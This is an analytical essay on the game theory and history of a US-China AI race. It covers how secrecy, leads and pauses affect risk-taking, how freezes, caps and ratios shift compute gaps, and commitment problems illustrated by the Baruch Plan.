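Governments usually have to guess how far ahead or behind they are, although the discussion so far has assumed that both states know exactly. In the Second World War, the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

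*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to Armstrong's model. The race's *decisiveness*, *m*, determines how much luck matters, and is the inverse of σ in the Roussel model. When *m* is low, a state with a small lead often loses. As *m* approaches infinity, the results converge to Armstrong's, where the state with the better score always wins.

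When two states know each other's positions, they take risks if they are nearly tied and are careful if one is far ahead. When each knows only its own position, a strong state is careful because it assumes that it is probably ahead, and a weak state takes risks because it assumes that it is probably behind. Secrecy can keep evenly matched states from taking risks, but it can also keep a weak state racing when it would have given up if it had known how far behind it was.

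Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6, and secrecy is safer above 6. So openness helps early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, but can do harm near the end, when a little extra speed decides the outcome.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
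|---|---|---|
| **Positions secret** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the race for intercontinental missiles |
| **Positions public** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: states that accepted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the Cold War missile race, the United States wrongly believed it was behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. A leading state that believes it is behind may take the same risks as a trailing one, so American estimates of Chinese AI progress could matter as much as the progress itself.

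Four selected cases can't test the model, though, and they have other explanations. States that gave up nuclear weapons under the treaty received civilian technology in return and risked retaliation if they cheated.

In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness also adds to the danger, as it would if the losing state kept testing its own unsafe systems. Overall risk then rises because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and because the likely loser tends to be the less careful of the two.

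### An experiment with paired players

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk of one rose with the share of their moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each extra round.

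Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60 percent, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The paper's title comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it.

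The evidence about race position is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next. This effect was barely significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead disappeared or reversed. The result was unplanned and met the usual 0.05 threshold in only one of two versions of the analysis, so it justifies another experiment, but the paper's title is stronger than the evidence supports.

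The result is even harder to apply to states. Both players started level, so a player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the opponent. This makes the effect of being behind hard to separate from the effect of having an opponent who takes more risks, whereas a state may be behind because it has fewer chips. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment had no shared catastrophe. And because the gap could grow by only half a step per round, the experiment provides little evidence about states that are hopelessly far behind. It does suggest that people respond more to a rival's recklessness than to the size of their own risk, which would be a problem for restraint if governments do the same.

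### Whether parity favours a truce

In Armstrong's model, a tie is the most dangerous position. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published in Lawfare, that a tie is the best time to call off the race. Writing after DeepSeek's r1 had alarmed Washington, they doubted that China had really caught up, but argued that if it had, the United States should race less.

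One analogy for the AI race is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might as well run. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race if they can, because each has a serious chance of dying.

Whether parity favours a truce depends on how bad losing is. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, cancelling it 0 and losing it −9. A state then prefers to cancel unless its chance of winning is above 90 percent, so two states with chances of 80 and 20 percent would both cancel, as would two equal states. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a state prefers to race whenever its chance is above 50 percent, so both are willing to cancel only at an exact tie. If losing is less bad than that, both prefer to race even at a tie. So parity favours a truce if states fear domination much more than they desire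 it, which Goldstein and Salib assume and which may well be true.

This is compatible with the result from Armstrong and colleagues, who calculated how careless the teams become if the race goes ahead. Goldstein and Salib instead compare having the race with not having it. A close race can be the most dangerous kind and also the kind both sides are most likely to want to cancel.

Wanting to cancel the race isn't enough, however, if the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Goldstein and Salib accept that each side would worry that the other was racing in secret, so their truce depends on verification, for which they suggest inspections and a joint laboratory.

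They disagree with the models about how much an extra step is worth near a tie. They argue that many supporters of racing believe in "momentum", where each step ahead is worth more than the last because AI helps build better AI or a larger economy. If momentum exists, the first step away from a tie is worth the least, and a rival can cancel it by taking the same step.

In a race with a finish line, the first step ahead of a tied rival adds the most to a state's chance of winning. With *m* at 10, moving ahead by 0.01 raises that chance by 2.5 percentage points from a tie, but by only about half a point if the state is already 0.3 ahead. The momentum argument also has a weakness. If small leads grow into large ones, a state that plans a few years ahead has a strong reason to take the first step before its rival does.

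### Pausing from behind

The forum essay *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically* argues that a laggard that can't win might as well lose safely, so it should stop first and make sure the leader knows it has stopped. The leader, no longer chased, could then slow down and work on safety. In May 2026 its author renounced most of the argument, partly because a short pause seemed unlikely to be long enough to make superintelligence safe. The essay still raises a good question about which state should move first.

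According to the essay, the laggard should pause if it meets four conditions:

- It has no chance of catching up at present speeds.
- The leader won't slow down enough on its own for the laggard to overtake it.
- The laggard would rather live in a world run by the leader than see an AI take over.
- Second place is worth nothing, so there is no consolation prize to race for.

If the laggard pauses, the leader should pause too, as long as it would notice the laggard restarting, it could restart in time to stay ahead, and no new method will appear during the pause that lets the laggard catch up.

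The first condition is the hardest to meet. After DeepSeek's quick response to o1, a Chinese government would have little reason to think that catching up was impossible. Even a small chance of catching up can keep a laggard racing, as in the Roussel example with a gap of 0.3. The third condition fails if the laggard hates the leader enough to prefer a disaster to the leader winning, which Armstrong and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues exclude. The fourth condition fails if a slightly worse superintelligence is still good enough for defence.

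But the essay's conditions are stricter than they need to be. In the Roussel example with a gap of 0.1 and *C* at 2, the two states race if they choose at the same time, and the laggard expects −0.07. If the laggard visibly stops first, the leader's best reply is to stop too, because it gets 0.73 by stopping and 0.51 by racing. The laggard then gets 0.27, even though it had a real chance of winning. If the leader stops first, the laggard's best reply is to race, so in this example the laggard has to make the offer.

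The essay's claim that the laggard needn't expect the leader to pause is true only if the laggard has no chance of winning to give up. In this example, stopping alone would leave the laggard with −0.20, which is worse than a mutual race, so it should stop only if it thinks the leader is at least 28 percent likely to follow.

Whether the leader can detect cheating matters even more. A laggard that restarts in secret has an expected payoff of 0.34, compared with 0.27 if it keeps its word. If the leader can detect a restart and race again at once, both sides are racing again and the laggard's expected payoff falls to −0.07. If the leader can't, it has to assume the laggard will cheat, so it won't stop in the first place.

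## Which forms of restraint favour the leader and which the laggard

Two states that agree to restraint must still decide what to limit. Some limits preserve the leader's advantage and others remove it, so which side benefits depends on that choice.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the laggard has 20, and both triple their compute every year. The numbers are invented, and measuring a state's strength in AI by compute alone is a simplification. Without an agreement, the leader has 300 units after one year and the laggard has 60. After three years they have 2,700 and 540.

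The laggard stays about a year and a half behind throughout. Its compute after *t* years is 20 × 3^*t*, which reaches the leader's present 100 when 3^*t* = 5. Taking logarithms gives *t* = ln 5 / ln 3, or 1.46 years. In general,

lag = ln(ratio) / ln(growth),

where the ratio is the leader's compute divided by the laggard's, and growth is the number by which both multiply their compute each year.

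### What each limit does to the gap

The table gives the position after three years if both states comply and grow as fast as the agreement allows.

| Agreement | Leader | Laggard | Ratio | Difference | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,700 | 540 | 5:1 | 2,160 | 1.5 years |
| Freeze at today's levels | 100 | 20 | 5:1 | 80 | no end while it lasts |
| Uniform slowdown to 1.5 times a year | 338 | 68 | 5:1 | 270 | 4 years |
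| Fixed ratio of 2:1 | 1,080 | 540 | 2:1 | 540 | 0.6 years |
| Common cap of 300 | 300 | 300 | 1:1 | 0 | none |
| Ban above 120 | 120 | 120 | 1:1 | 0 | none |
| Limit on deployment only (compute for research) | 2,700 | 540 | 5:1 | 2,160 | 1.5 years |

A freeze keeps the laggard at a fifth of the leader's compute for as long as the agreement lasts. When it ends, the leader is still a year and a half ahead.

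A common cap of 300 doesn't affect anyone for the first year. Then the leader has to stop growing, while the laggard keeps tripling and reaches 300 about 2.5 years from the start. A higher cap would only postpone this, because the laggard would still arrive 1.46 years after the leader. Each year the leader spends waiting at the cap takes a year off its lead. This assumes that the laggard can keep tripling its compute. If it could only double its compute each year, it would need 3.9 years to reach the cap, and if it couldn't get more chips, it would never reach it.

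A ban on compute above a threshold that only the leader is near has the same effect sooner. If the threshold is 120, the leader has to stop growing after two months, while the laggard can continue for about twenty months. If the ban ends after three years, both resume growing with equal compute, though the leader may still have better researchers or chip factories.

A fixed ratio can favour either side, depending on the number. A 5:1 ratio lets both states grow but stops the laggard from catching up. Under a 2:1 ratio, the leader has to wait ten months until the laggard has 50 units, and then both can triple their compute each year again. Naval treaties between the world wars fixed ratios of this kind for warships.

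In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Whether a slowdown helps the laggard catch up depends on who has to slow down. Suppose one state leads another by 5:1 and both are tripling each year. If both slow to growing 1.5 times a year, the ratio stays at 5:1. If only the leader slows to that rate, the laggard draws level in 2.3 years. Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing" strategy resembles the second case, since its trailing player never slows down.

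A limit on deployment but not research lets both states build stronger systems in their laboratories. If neither may release anything that needs more than 100 units, their public systems are equally good after a year and a half. By then the leader has 500 units for research and the laggard has 100. The leader loses sales but keeps its advantage, and the laggard can no longer see how far behind it is.

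### Ratio, difference and time

Whether the uniform slowdown helps the leader depends on how one measures the gap. The ratio is 5:1 with or without the slowdown. The absolute difference seems to favour the laggard, since after three years it is 270 units instead of 2,160, but the leader's head start grows from a year and a half to four years.

The ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's is probably the best measure of the lead when the two states' AI systems work directly against each other, as when one side's AI searches for flaws in software that the other side's AI is trying to fix. The absolute difference in compute matters more if the leader could turn its spare compute into something the laggard has to match unit for unit, such as AI workers or drones. The time the laggard needs to catch up matters most if some level of compute brings a weapon that the other side can't counter.

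If such a weapon takes 1,000 units, the leader gets it after 2.1 years without a slowdown and the laggard after 3.6. With the slowdown, the leader gets it after 5.7 years and the laggard after 9.6. The laggard gains 3.6 years of safety, but then faces an armed rival for 3.9 years instead of 1.5.

A longer head start also allows the leader to be more careful. It could stop on its own for nearly four years before the laggard caught up. But a year in a slow race brings less progress than a year in a fast one, and the leader's compute grows fivefold over its lead in either case. The extra time still matters for things that don't slow down when AI does, such as elections, wars and the construction of chip factories.

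### Copying and falling costs

So far, the laggard has had to match the leader's compute, but it can also copy what the leader has built. One method is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI, said that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (small units of text or other data) from American models. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports that, according to the agencies, this had been going on since at least late 2024, potentially with the Chinese government's knowledge.

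In an unrestricted race, a laggard that copies each of the leader's advances within four months stays four months behind, because the leader keeps advancing. If a pause stops only the leader, the laggard catches up in four months. Copying can't take it past the leader, so a laggard with no ideas or chips of its own would then advance no further.

A deployment limit makes copying harder, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. It therefore suits a leader that loses its advantage mainly through its public products. It wouldn't stop spies from stealing the model itself.

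Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose the compute needed halves every year. After about 2.3 years, a laggard frozen at 20 units could build a system that takes 100 units today. If the freeze covers only compute, the leader benefits from the same improvements and stays ahead. If the agreement also forbids systems more capable than today's best, the leader can't use the improvements to advance, but the laggard can use them to catch up until both reach the same limit.

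### The American case that restraint helps China

American officials often say a pause would give China the lead, while some Chinese critics say it would protect America's lead. On 13 September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said in an interview reported by TheWrap. He was happy for the leading companies to slow down by themselves.

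Johnson was talking about an American law, which wouldn't bind China. If the leader in the example stops alone, the laggard passes it after a year and a half, so a long American moratorium would have the effect he fears. After a six-month moratorium, the leader would still have almost three times the laggard's compute. A voluntary pause by American companies, which Johnson said would be "fine", may be easier to end, but it would reduce the lead as much as a moratorium of the same length.

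Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also assumed that America would be pausing alone. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said on 8 September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. A week later he told a House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. If Chinese companies depend on copying as heavily as he suggested, they could catch up with a paused America but would struggle to get far ahead of it. Bessent also testified that the United States had a substantial lead in advanced chips, and that lead would slow China down too.

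President Trump was less opposed to limits after his party lost the midterm elections in November. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) contains Ross Douthat's interview with him at the White House. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* quotes Trump saying "I don't mind guardrails" and reports that he didn't want regulations to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him saying that China had none, so he too was thinking of limits that would bind only one side.

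According to The Insider's *Трамп признал, что его депортационная политика оказалась слишком жесткой*, a Russian report on the interview, Trump put China one year behind. If compute triples every year, a one-year lead means America has three times China's compute. If guardrails cut America's annual growth from 3 times to 2.7 times while China kept tripling, the lead would last about ten years. If they cut it to 1.5 times, the lead would last a year and seven months. Light safety rules would therefore not quickly push America into a distant second place.

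ChinaTalk argued against pausing in reply to a 2023 open letter that asked for a halt of at least six months. It feared that China might catch up briefly, expect to fall behind again, and attack Taiwan while it had the chance. Unlike a freeze, a common cap that both sides expect to end could create this situation, because the laggard would reach parity and then have reason to fear losing it.

### Would China cheat?

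*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, considers an agreement that China also signs. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American courts make American companies comply, and because it is behind in models and hardware and so gains if others slow down while it speeds up.

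If both sides comply, a common cap brings the laggard closer to the leader, but a freeze or a uniform slowdown doesn't, at least when both sides would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

Cheating changes this, but a lead gives some protection against it. If the laggard breaks a freeze and secretly triples its compute each year, it has only 35 units after six months to the leader's 100. It needs a year and a half to catch up, and by then it has to hide four times as much compute as it declared. Under a common cap of 300, the laggard has no reason to cheat until it reaches the cap, but by then it has caught up with the leader, and six months of secret growth would give it 520 units to the leader's 300. A leader that expects cheating should therefore prefer a freeze, although a freeze also gives the laggard more reason to cheat.

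Dodge and Hochberg consider verification close to impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) This is a serious problem for rules on how a model may be used, but less so for limits on the number of chips. They reply that chips get past controls too, citing three men charged in Singapore in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Yet they also want the United States to deny chips to China, including chips already sold, and a government able to enforce that would know a lot about where the chips were.

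Their evidence that Beijing intends to cheat is indirect. They cite China's record on trade agreements and German and Soviet breaches of the Versailles Treaty and arms control agreements, respectively, but no Chinese document or statement about AI. They acknowledge that other governments knew about the Versailles violations and lacked the will to act. Better inspection wouldn't have solved that, so a leader also has to decide in advance what it will do if it catches a rival cheating.

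It also isn't clear that China has asked for a freeze. Its July 2025 action plan, which Dodge and Hochberg criticise, proposes international cooperation, shared technology and a new world AI organisation. By their account, the plan would spread the leader's technology and use regulation to slow the leader's progress. That would help a laggard, but it is very different from a freeze.

### Russia's proposal at The Hague

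A trailing power once asked for a freeze. In August 1898, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia proposed an international conference on armaments, which met at The Hague in May 1899. A Russian circular from January 1899, reprinted in Econlib's *Part III, Note A, The Czar and Disarmament*, called for "placing a term on the present progressive augmentation of armaments", meaning an end to their growth.

The tsar may have been sincere, but his finance minister, Count Witte, had practical motives. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Witte thought a ten-year moratorium could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level. A historian quoted by Econlib describes Russia as comparatively "backward", with its finances "strained to the utmost". Germany and Britain were arming quickly, and Russia struggled to pay for the new rapid-fire field guns.

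In the compute example, a freeze is a poor deal for the laggard, which could otherwise have kept increasing its compute as fast as the leader. A freeze is better for a laggard that can't keep pace, as Russia feared it couldn't. If the leader triples its compute each year and the laggard can only double its own, the leader's advantage grows from 5:1 to about 17:1 in three years. A freeze prevents that and saves the laggard money.

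But a freeze alone wouldn't have brought Germany down to Russia's level. Russia would have had to catch up in something the freeze didn't cover, perhaps by investing the savings in industry. An AI agreement could leave a similar gap. If it froze model training but not chip factory construction, a laggard could build factories during the freeze and be in a stronger position afterward.

At the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, many delegates suspected that Russia was asking for restraint because it couldn't keep up. The conference agreed no general limit on armaments, but it banned gas attacks, dum-dum bullets and, for five years, dropping projectiles from balloons.

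Russia's case fits well with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a laggard may want arms control because it is behind. Russia stood to gain from a freeze that everyone obeyed, so their claim about cheating isn't needed to explain the case. Whether China has a similar reason to want a freeze depends on how fast its compute can grow.

### What each side should ask for

A leader that expects the laggard to keep pace should ask for a freeze, a uniform slowdown, or a fixed ratio between the two sides that is close to the present one. If it worries mainly that the laggard will copy it, it should also ask for a limit on deployment. A leader that expects to pull further ahead has less to gain from any of these measures. It gives up least under a uniform slowdown, which lengthens its head start.

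A laggard that can keep growing should ask for a common cap, or a ban that applies only to the frontier, along with access to the chips it needs to reach that limit. If it can't keep growing, it should ask for a freeze, as Russia did.

Few forms of restraint favour both the leader and the laggard, but partially narrowing the gap can satisfy both. In the Roussel model with a gap of 0.1 and *C* at 2, the laggard refused a mutual pause that preserved the gap, because it could expect 0.27 from the pause and 0.34 from racing alone. If the agreement instead closed the gap completely before anyone won, each state would expect 0.50. The laggard would then comply, but the leader would refuse because it could get 0.51 by racing alone at the start.

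Closing the gap to 0.02 gives the leader 0.55 and the laggard 0.45. Neither state can then do better by racing alone, either at the start or after the gap has narrowed. If a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a compute ratio of 5:1, and the gap grows with the logarithm of that ratio, a gap of 0.02 corresponds to about 1.4:1. The leader therefore has to give up most of its lead to get an agreement that the laggard will keep. If *C* were above 2.79, the leader wouldn't have to give up any of its lead, because the laggard would be frightened enough to accept the present gap.

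## Why a laggard fears that a temporary pause becomes permanent

A leader that wants a pause without giving up its lead could offer to share the benefits later, for example by giving the laggard access to its best systems once the pause ends. But by then the leader may no longer need the laggard's cooperation, and the laggard may be too weak to hold it to the promise.

This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have the reason and the power to break it. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* uses the idea to explain why states fight wars when a settlement would have left both better off. This can happen even when neither state lies or misreads the other's motives, because no higher authority can hold them to their word.

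### Promises that a stronger state won't keep

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a condition under which such deals fail. Two states divide something worth 1 a year, indefinitely. Either can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys a fifth of its value.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and a war would reduce its value to 0.8. One state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war now but will have only a 10 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 a year to it. If it waits, its rival will be able to get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting and won't settle for less. That leaves the weakening state at most 0.28, so it fights now. The rival would gladly promise it 0.35 to prevent the war, but would have no reason to keep that promise next year.

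If the weakening state's chance fell only to 20 percent, the rival could insist on 0.64. That would leave 0.36, and the weakening state would keep the peace. For states that value later years almost as much as the present one, peace breaks down if

shift × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where the shift is the change in the chance of winning and *d* is the share that fighting destroys. With *d* at 0.2, the shift has to be larger than 25 percentage points.

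For a laggard considering a pause, the alternative is usually racing rather than war, but the same reasoning applies. The laggard compares what it can get by racing today with what the leader will have to concede after the pause. The condition also shows why fear of catastrophe makes the laggard more willing to pause. If racing destroyed half of everything the two states could share, no shift in power would be large enough to make the laggard race.

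Sometimes the concession itself causes the shift. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and the Soviet Union attacked. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that states can avoid war through a long series of concessions if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining can break down when a single concession shifts it sharply. A laggard could therefore accept a pause in which it loses a little ground each month, but not one during which the leader might make a sudden breakthrough.

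### What the leader keeps during a pause

Suppose both states agree to stop training larger models for two years. The leader has 100 units of compute and the laggard has 20, as in the earlier example.

Under a ban on training larger models, the leader keeps its chips and can still use them. It also keeps its released models, which continue to earn money, and any stronger ones it has never shown outsiders. It can use all of these for research, with AI systems writing code and running experiments.

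Suppose this research doubles what the leader gets from each chip every year, but multiplies what the laggard gets by only 1.5 because it has fewer chips and weaker models. After two years, the leader's advantage has grown from 5:1 to 8.9:1, though neither state has added a chip or broken the agreement. If both states then go back to tripling their compute each year, the leader's head start is two years instead of one and a half. These growth rates are invented, and the gap would grow less if the leader's new methods leaked as quickly as those behind o1 did.

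The leader may also control when the pause ends. If the agreement lasts until development is "safe", the leader will have done most of the safety research and hold most of the evidence. It could declare the problem solved when its own next model is ready, or insist on another two years. Because it will be stronger by then, it can threaten heavier penalties than before against a laggard that wants to resume development. The original terms for ending the pause were a promise about how the leader would behave once it had more power, the kind of promise Fearon and Powell expect states to break.

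### Models that nobody outside has seen

The laggard can test the leader's public models, but it has to guess what the leader is keeping in its laboratories. Even an honest leader would therefore find it hard to reassure the laggard.

Japan had a similar difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan was willing to compromise, and Russia might have been too if it had known how strong Japan was. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

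Japan wanted to show that it was stronger than it looked, whereas an AI leader asking for a pause would want to show that it had no better AI in reserve. Its rival would have little reason to take its word for this, and to prove it the leader would have to open its laboratories to that rival, which might copy what it found there.

In one version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh examine how a company could build a hidden lead after an agreement. Two companies start level, and each sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the delay is a year, a company that cheats gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't recover the lost ground.

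When the risk of disaster is low, the agreement fails however short the delay, and when the risk is high enough, it can survive any delay. At intermediate risks, it survives only if the delay is below a maximum, which rises steeply with the risk. With a constant hazard and the profit and discounting figures from one of the paper's examples, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long.

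The laggard's position is worse in reality than in this model, because a real leader may already have a hidden lead when the pause begins. In the model, an internal system also produces neither profit nor risk until its owner deploys it, but a real company could use an unreleased system for research as soon as it was finished.

### Why a leader may not want to wait

A leader whose lead is shrinking has the opposite worry. It is now the weakening state in Powell's example, and it can demand less the longer it waits.

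According to Fearon, a declining state can feel this pressure even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it also fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. In 1914, Russia's growing army alarmed German leaders. A stronger Russia could have pursued its aims in the Balkans more aggressively at Austria's expense, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon doesn't think this caused the First World War by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But it made them more willing to risk a war.

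The United States considered the same question when it was ahead in nuclear weapons. In a 1953 letter quoted by Powell, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. The United States never started that war, so a leading power can be tempted for years without acting.

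The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state that is about to build superintelligence, and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before the state succeeds. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but in Fearon's terms it would be *preventive*, because the attacker would fear a later shift in power, whereas a pre-emptive attacker wants the advantage of striking first.

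A leader has options short of war. It can race while it is still ahead, or propose a treaty that freezes its lead. But the laggard's promise to keep the treaty is no more reliable than the leader's. A laggard that builds chip factories during the freeze will eventually be able to leave the treaty on terms that favor it. A leader that foresees this will ask for a wider freeze, which the laggard will see even more as an attempt to keep it down.

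The leader and the laggard can each believe that their relative position will worsen over time. The leader may expect the laggard to catch up by copying its technology, while the laggard expects the leader's AI to start improving itself and widen its lead. Each then has a reason to act early, even though they can't both be right.

### When relative gains block a deal

Concern about relative gains could also lead the laggard to refuse a pause that would make it safer. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this concern central to *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), a realist reply to scholars who were more hopeful about international institutions. In his formula, a state values cooperation at its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its partner gains more.

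Snidal replied in 1991 that the concern weakens when more states compete. Suppose the two states in the earlier agreement, which gained 10 points and 6, belong to a group of five equals, and the other three get nothing from the deal. The state that gains 6 falls 4 points behind its partner but moves 6 points ahead of each of the others. Refusing the deal would keep it level with its partner but give up its lead over the other three, a lead it could not gain if only two states competed.

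In Grieco's formula, *k* is part of what a state wants. Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), showed that states can behave this way even if they care only about their own gains. In his model, states can attack each other. If war would do a state so little harm that it would use a military advantage, its partner has to worry about any deal that would give it such an advantage, and cooperation breaks down. If war would do too much harm for either to start one, they can accept unequal gains.

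Cooperation between rivals often depends on repeated dealings, which let each punish the other for past cheating. Fearon, citing Powell's 1991 article, argues that this fails when cheating can eliminate the victim. His example is two gunslingers who each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. However long they expect to live in the same town, neither can rely on retaliating later, because the other's first shot may kill him.

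The United States and China should worry about relative gains to the extent that either could use an AI lead against the other. Both have nuclear weapons, which make war between them extremely destructive. China would have little to fear in the short term from a lead that only made American offices more productive. It would have much more to fear from a system that could find and disable its nuclear forces, and it can't be sure which kind of lead a pause would preserve.

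### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, inspect and license the rest, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives.

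The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how only when an "adequate" system of control was working and punishments were in place. Baruch's plan would take effect in stages, but he left these to be set in a later charter. Until the plan reached the right stage, the United States could keep its bombs and make more.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to make its concessions before the United States gave up its bombs. One of the first tasks of the proposed international authority was to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. The Soviet Union would also have had to admit inspectors, hand control of dangerous nuclear plants to the authority, and give up its Security Council veto over punishments for violations. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium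 deposits and lost time on its own bomb, while the United States would still have been armed.

Baruch had reason to fear the opposite. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch. But once the basic information was widely known and the authority had plants in several countries, a state that seized one of those plants might need only 12 months. A country asked to give up a winning weapon, he said, "must have more than words to reassure it".

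Five days later, Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union with a proposal that put disarmament before inspection. His draft treaty, summarised in a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), banned the use, production and possession of atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months of signing. States would also have to pass laws against violations within six months, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A committee would consider inspection and sanctions. The United States would therefore have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Stalin had already started a crash programme to build one in August 1945.

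The two sides later moved closer on inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files. In October 1946, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned his government that it appeared to oppose any verification. That month, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, but in November he added international inspection to the Soviet position with Stalin's approval. The commission then endorsed Baruch's proposals with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from being adopted.

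The Soviets never agreed with the Americans and British on the order of production quotas and a ban on atomic weapons. In November 1948, Soviet negotiators had instructions to treat quotas as useless without a ban, and the Americans and British disagreed.

A better sequence probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They point to conflicting interests around the world and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945, and say that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't give up his.

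Gromyko's remark fits two explanations. Stalin may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, so no timetable would have mattered. Or he may have wanted it because he was sure the Americans would keep theirs, in which case the commitment problem did matter. One failed negotiation isn't enough to show which is right. More broadly, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

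AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make the problem harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that outsiders can verify nuclear developments more easily than AI developments, and that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack. Once it has that ability, a nuclear laggard could stop worrying about the leader's larger arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this for AI, so there may be no level of AI capability at which a laggard could safely let the leader stay ahead.

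## How large the compute gap between the United States and China is

The 5:1 compute ratio in the earlier examples was invented, but it matches an estimate for 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power of known AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent. Newer estimates range from about 7:1 to 25:1, depending on what they count. Yet the best Chinese models perform about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier.

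### Chips already installed

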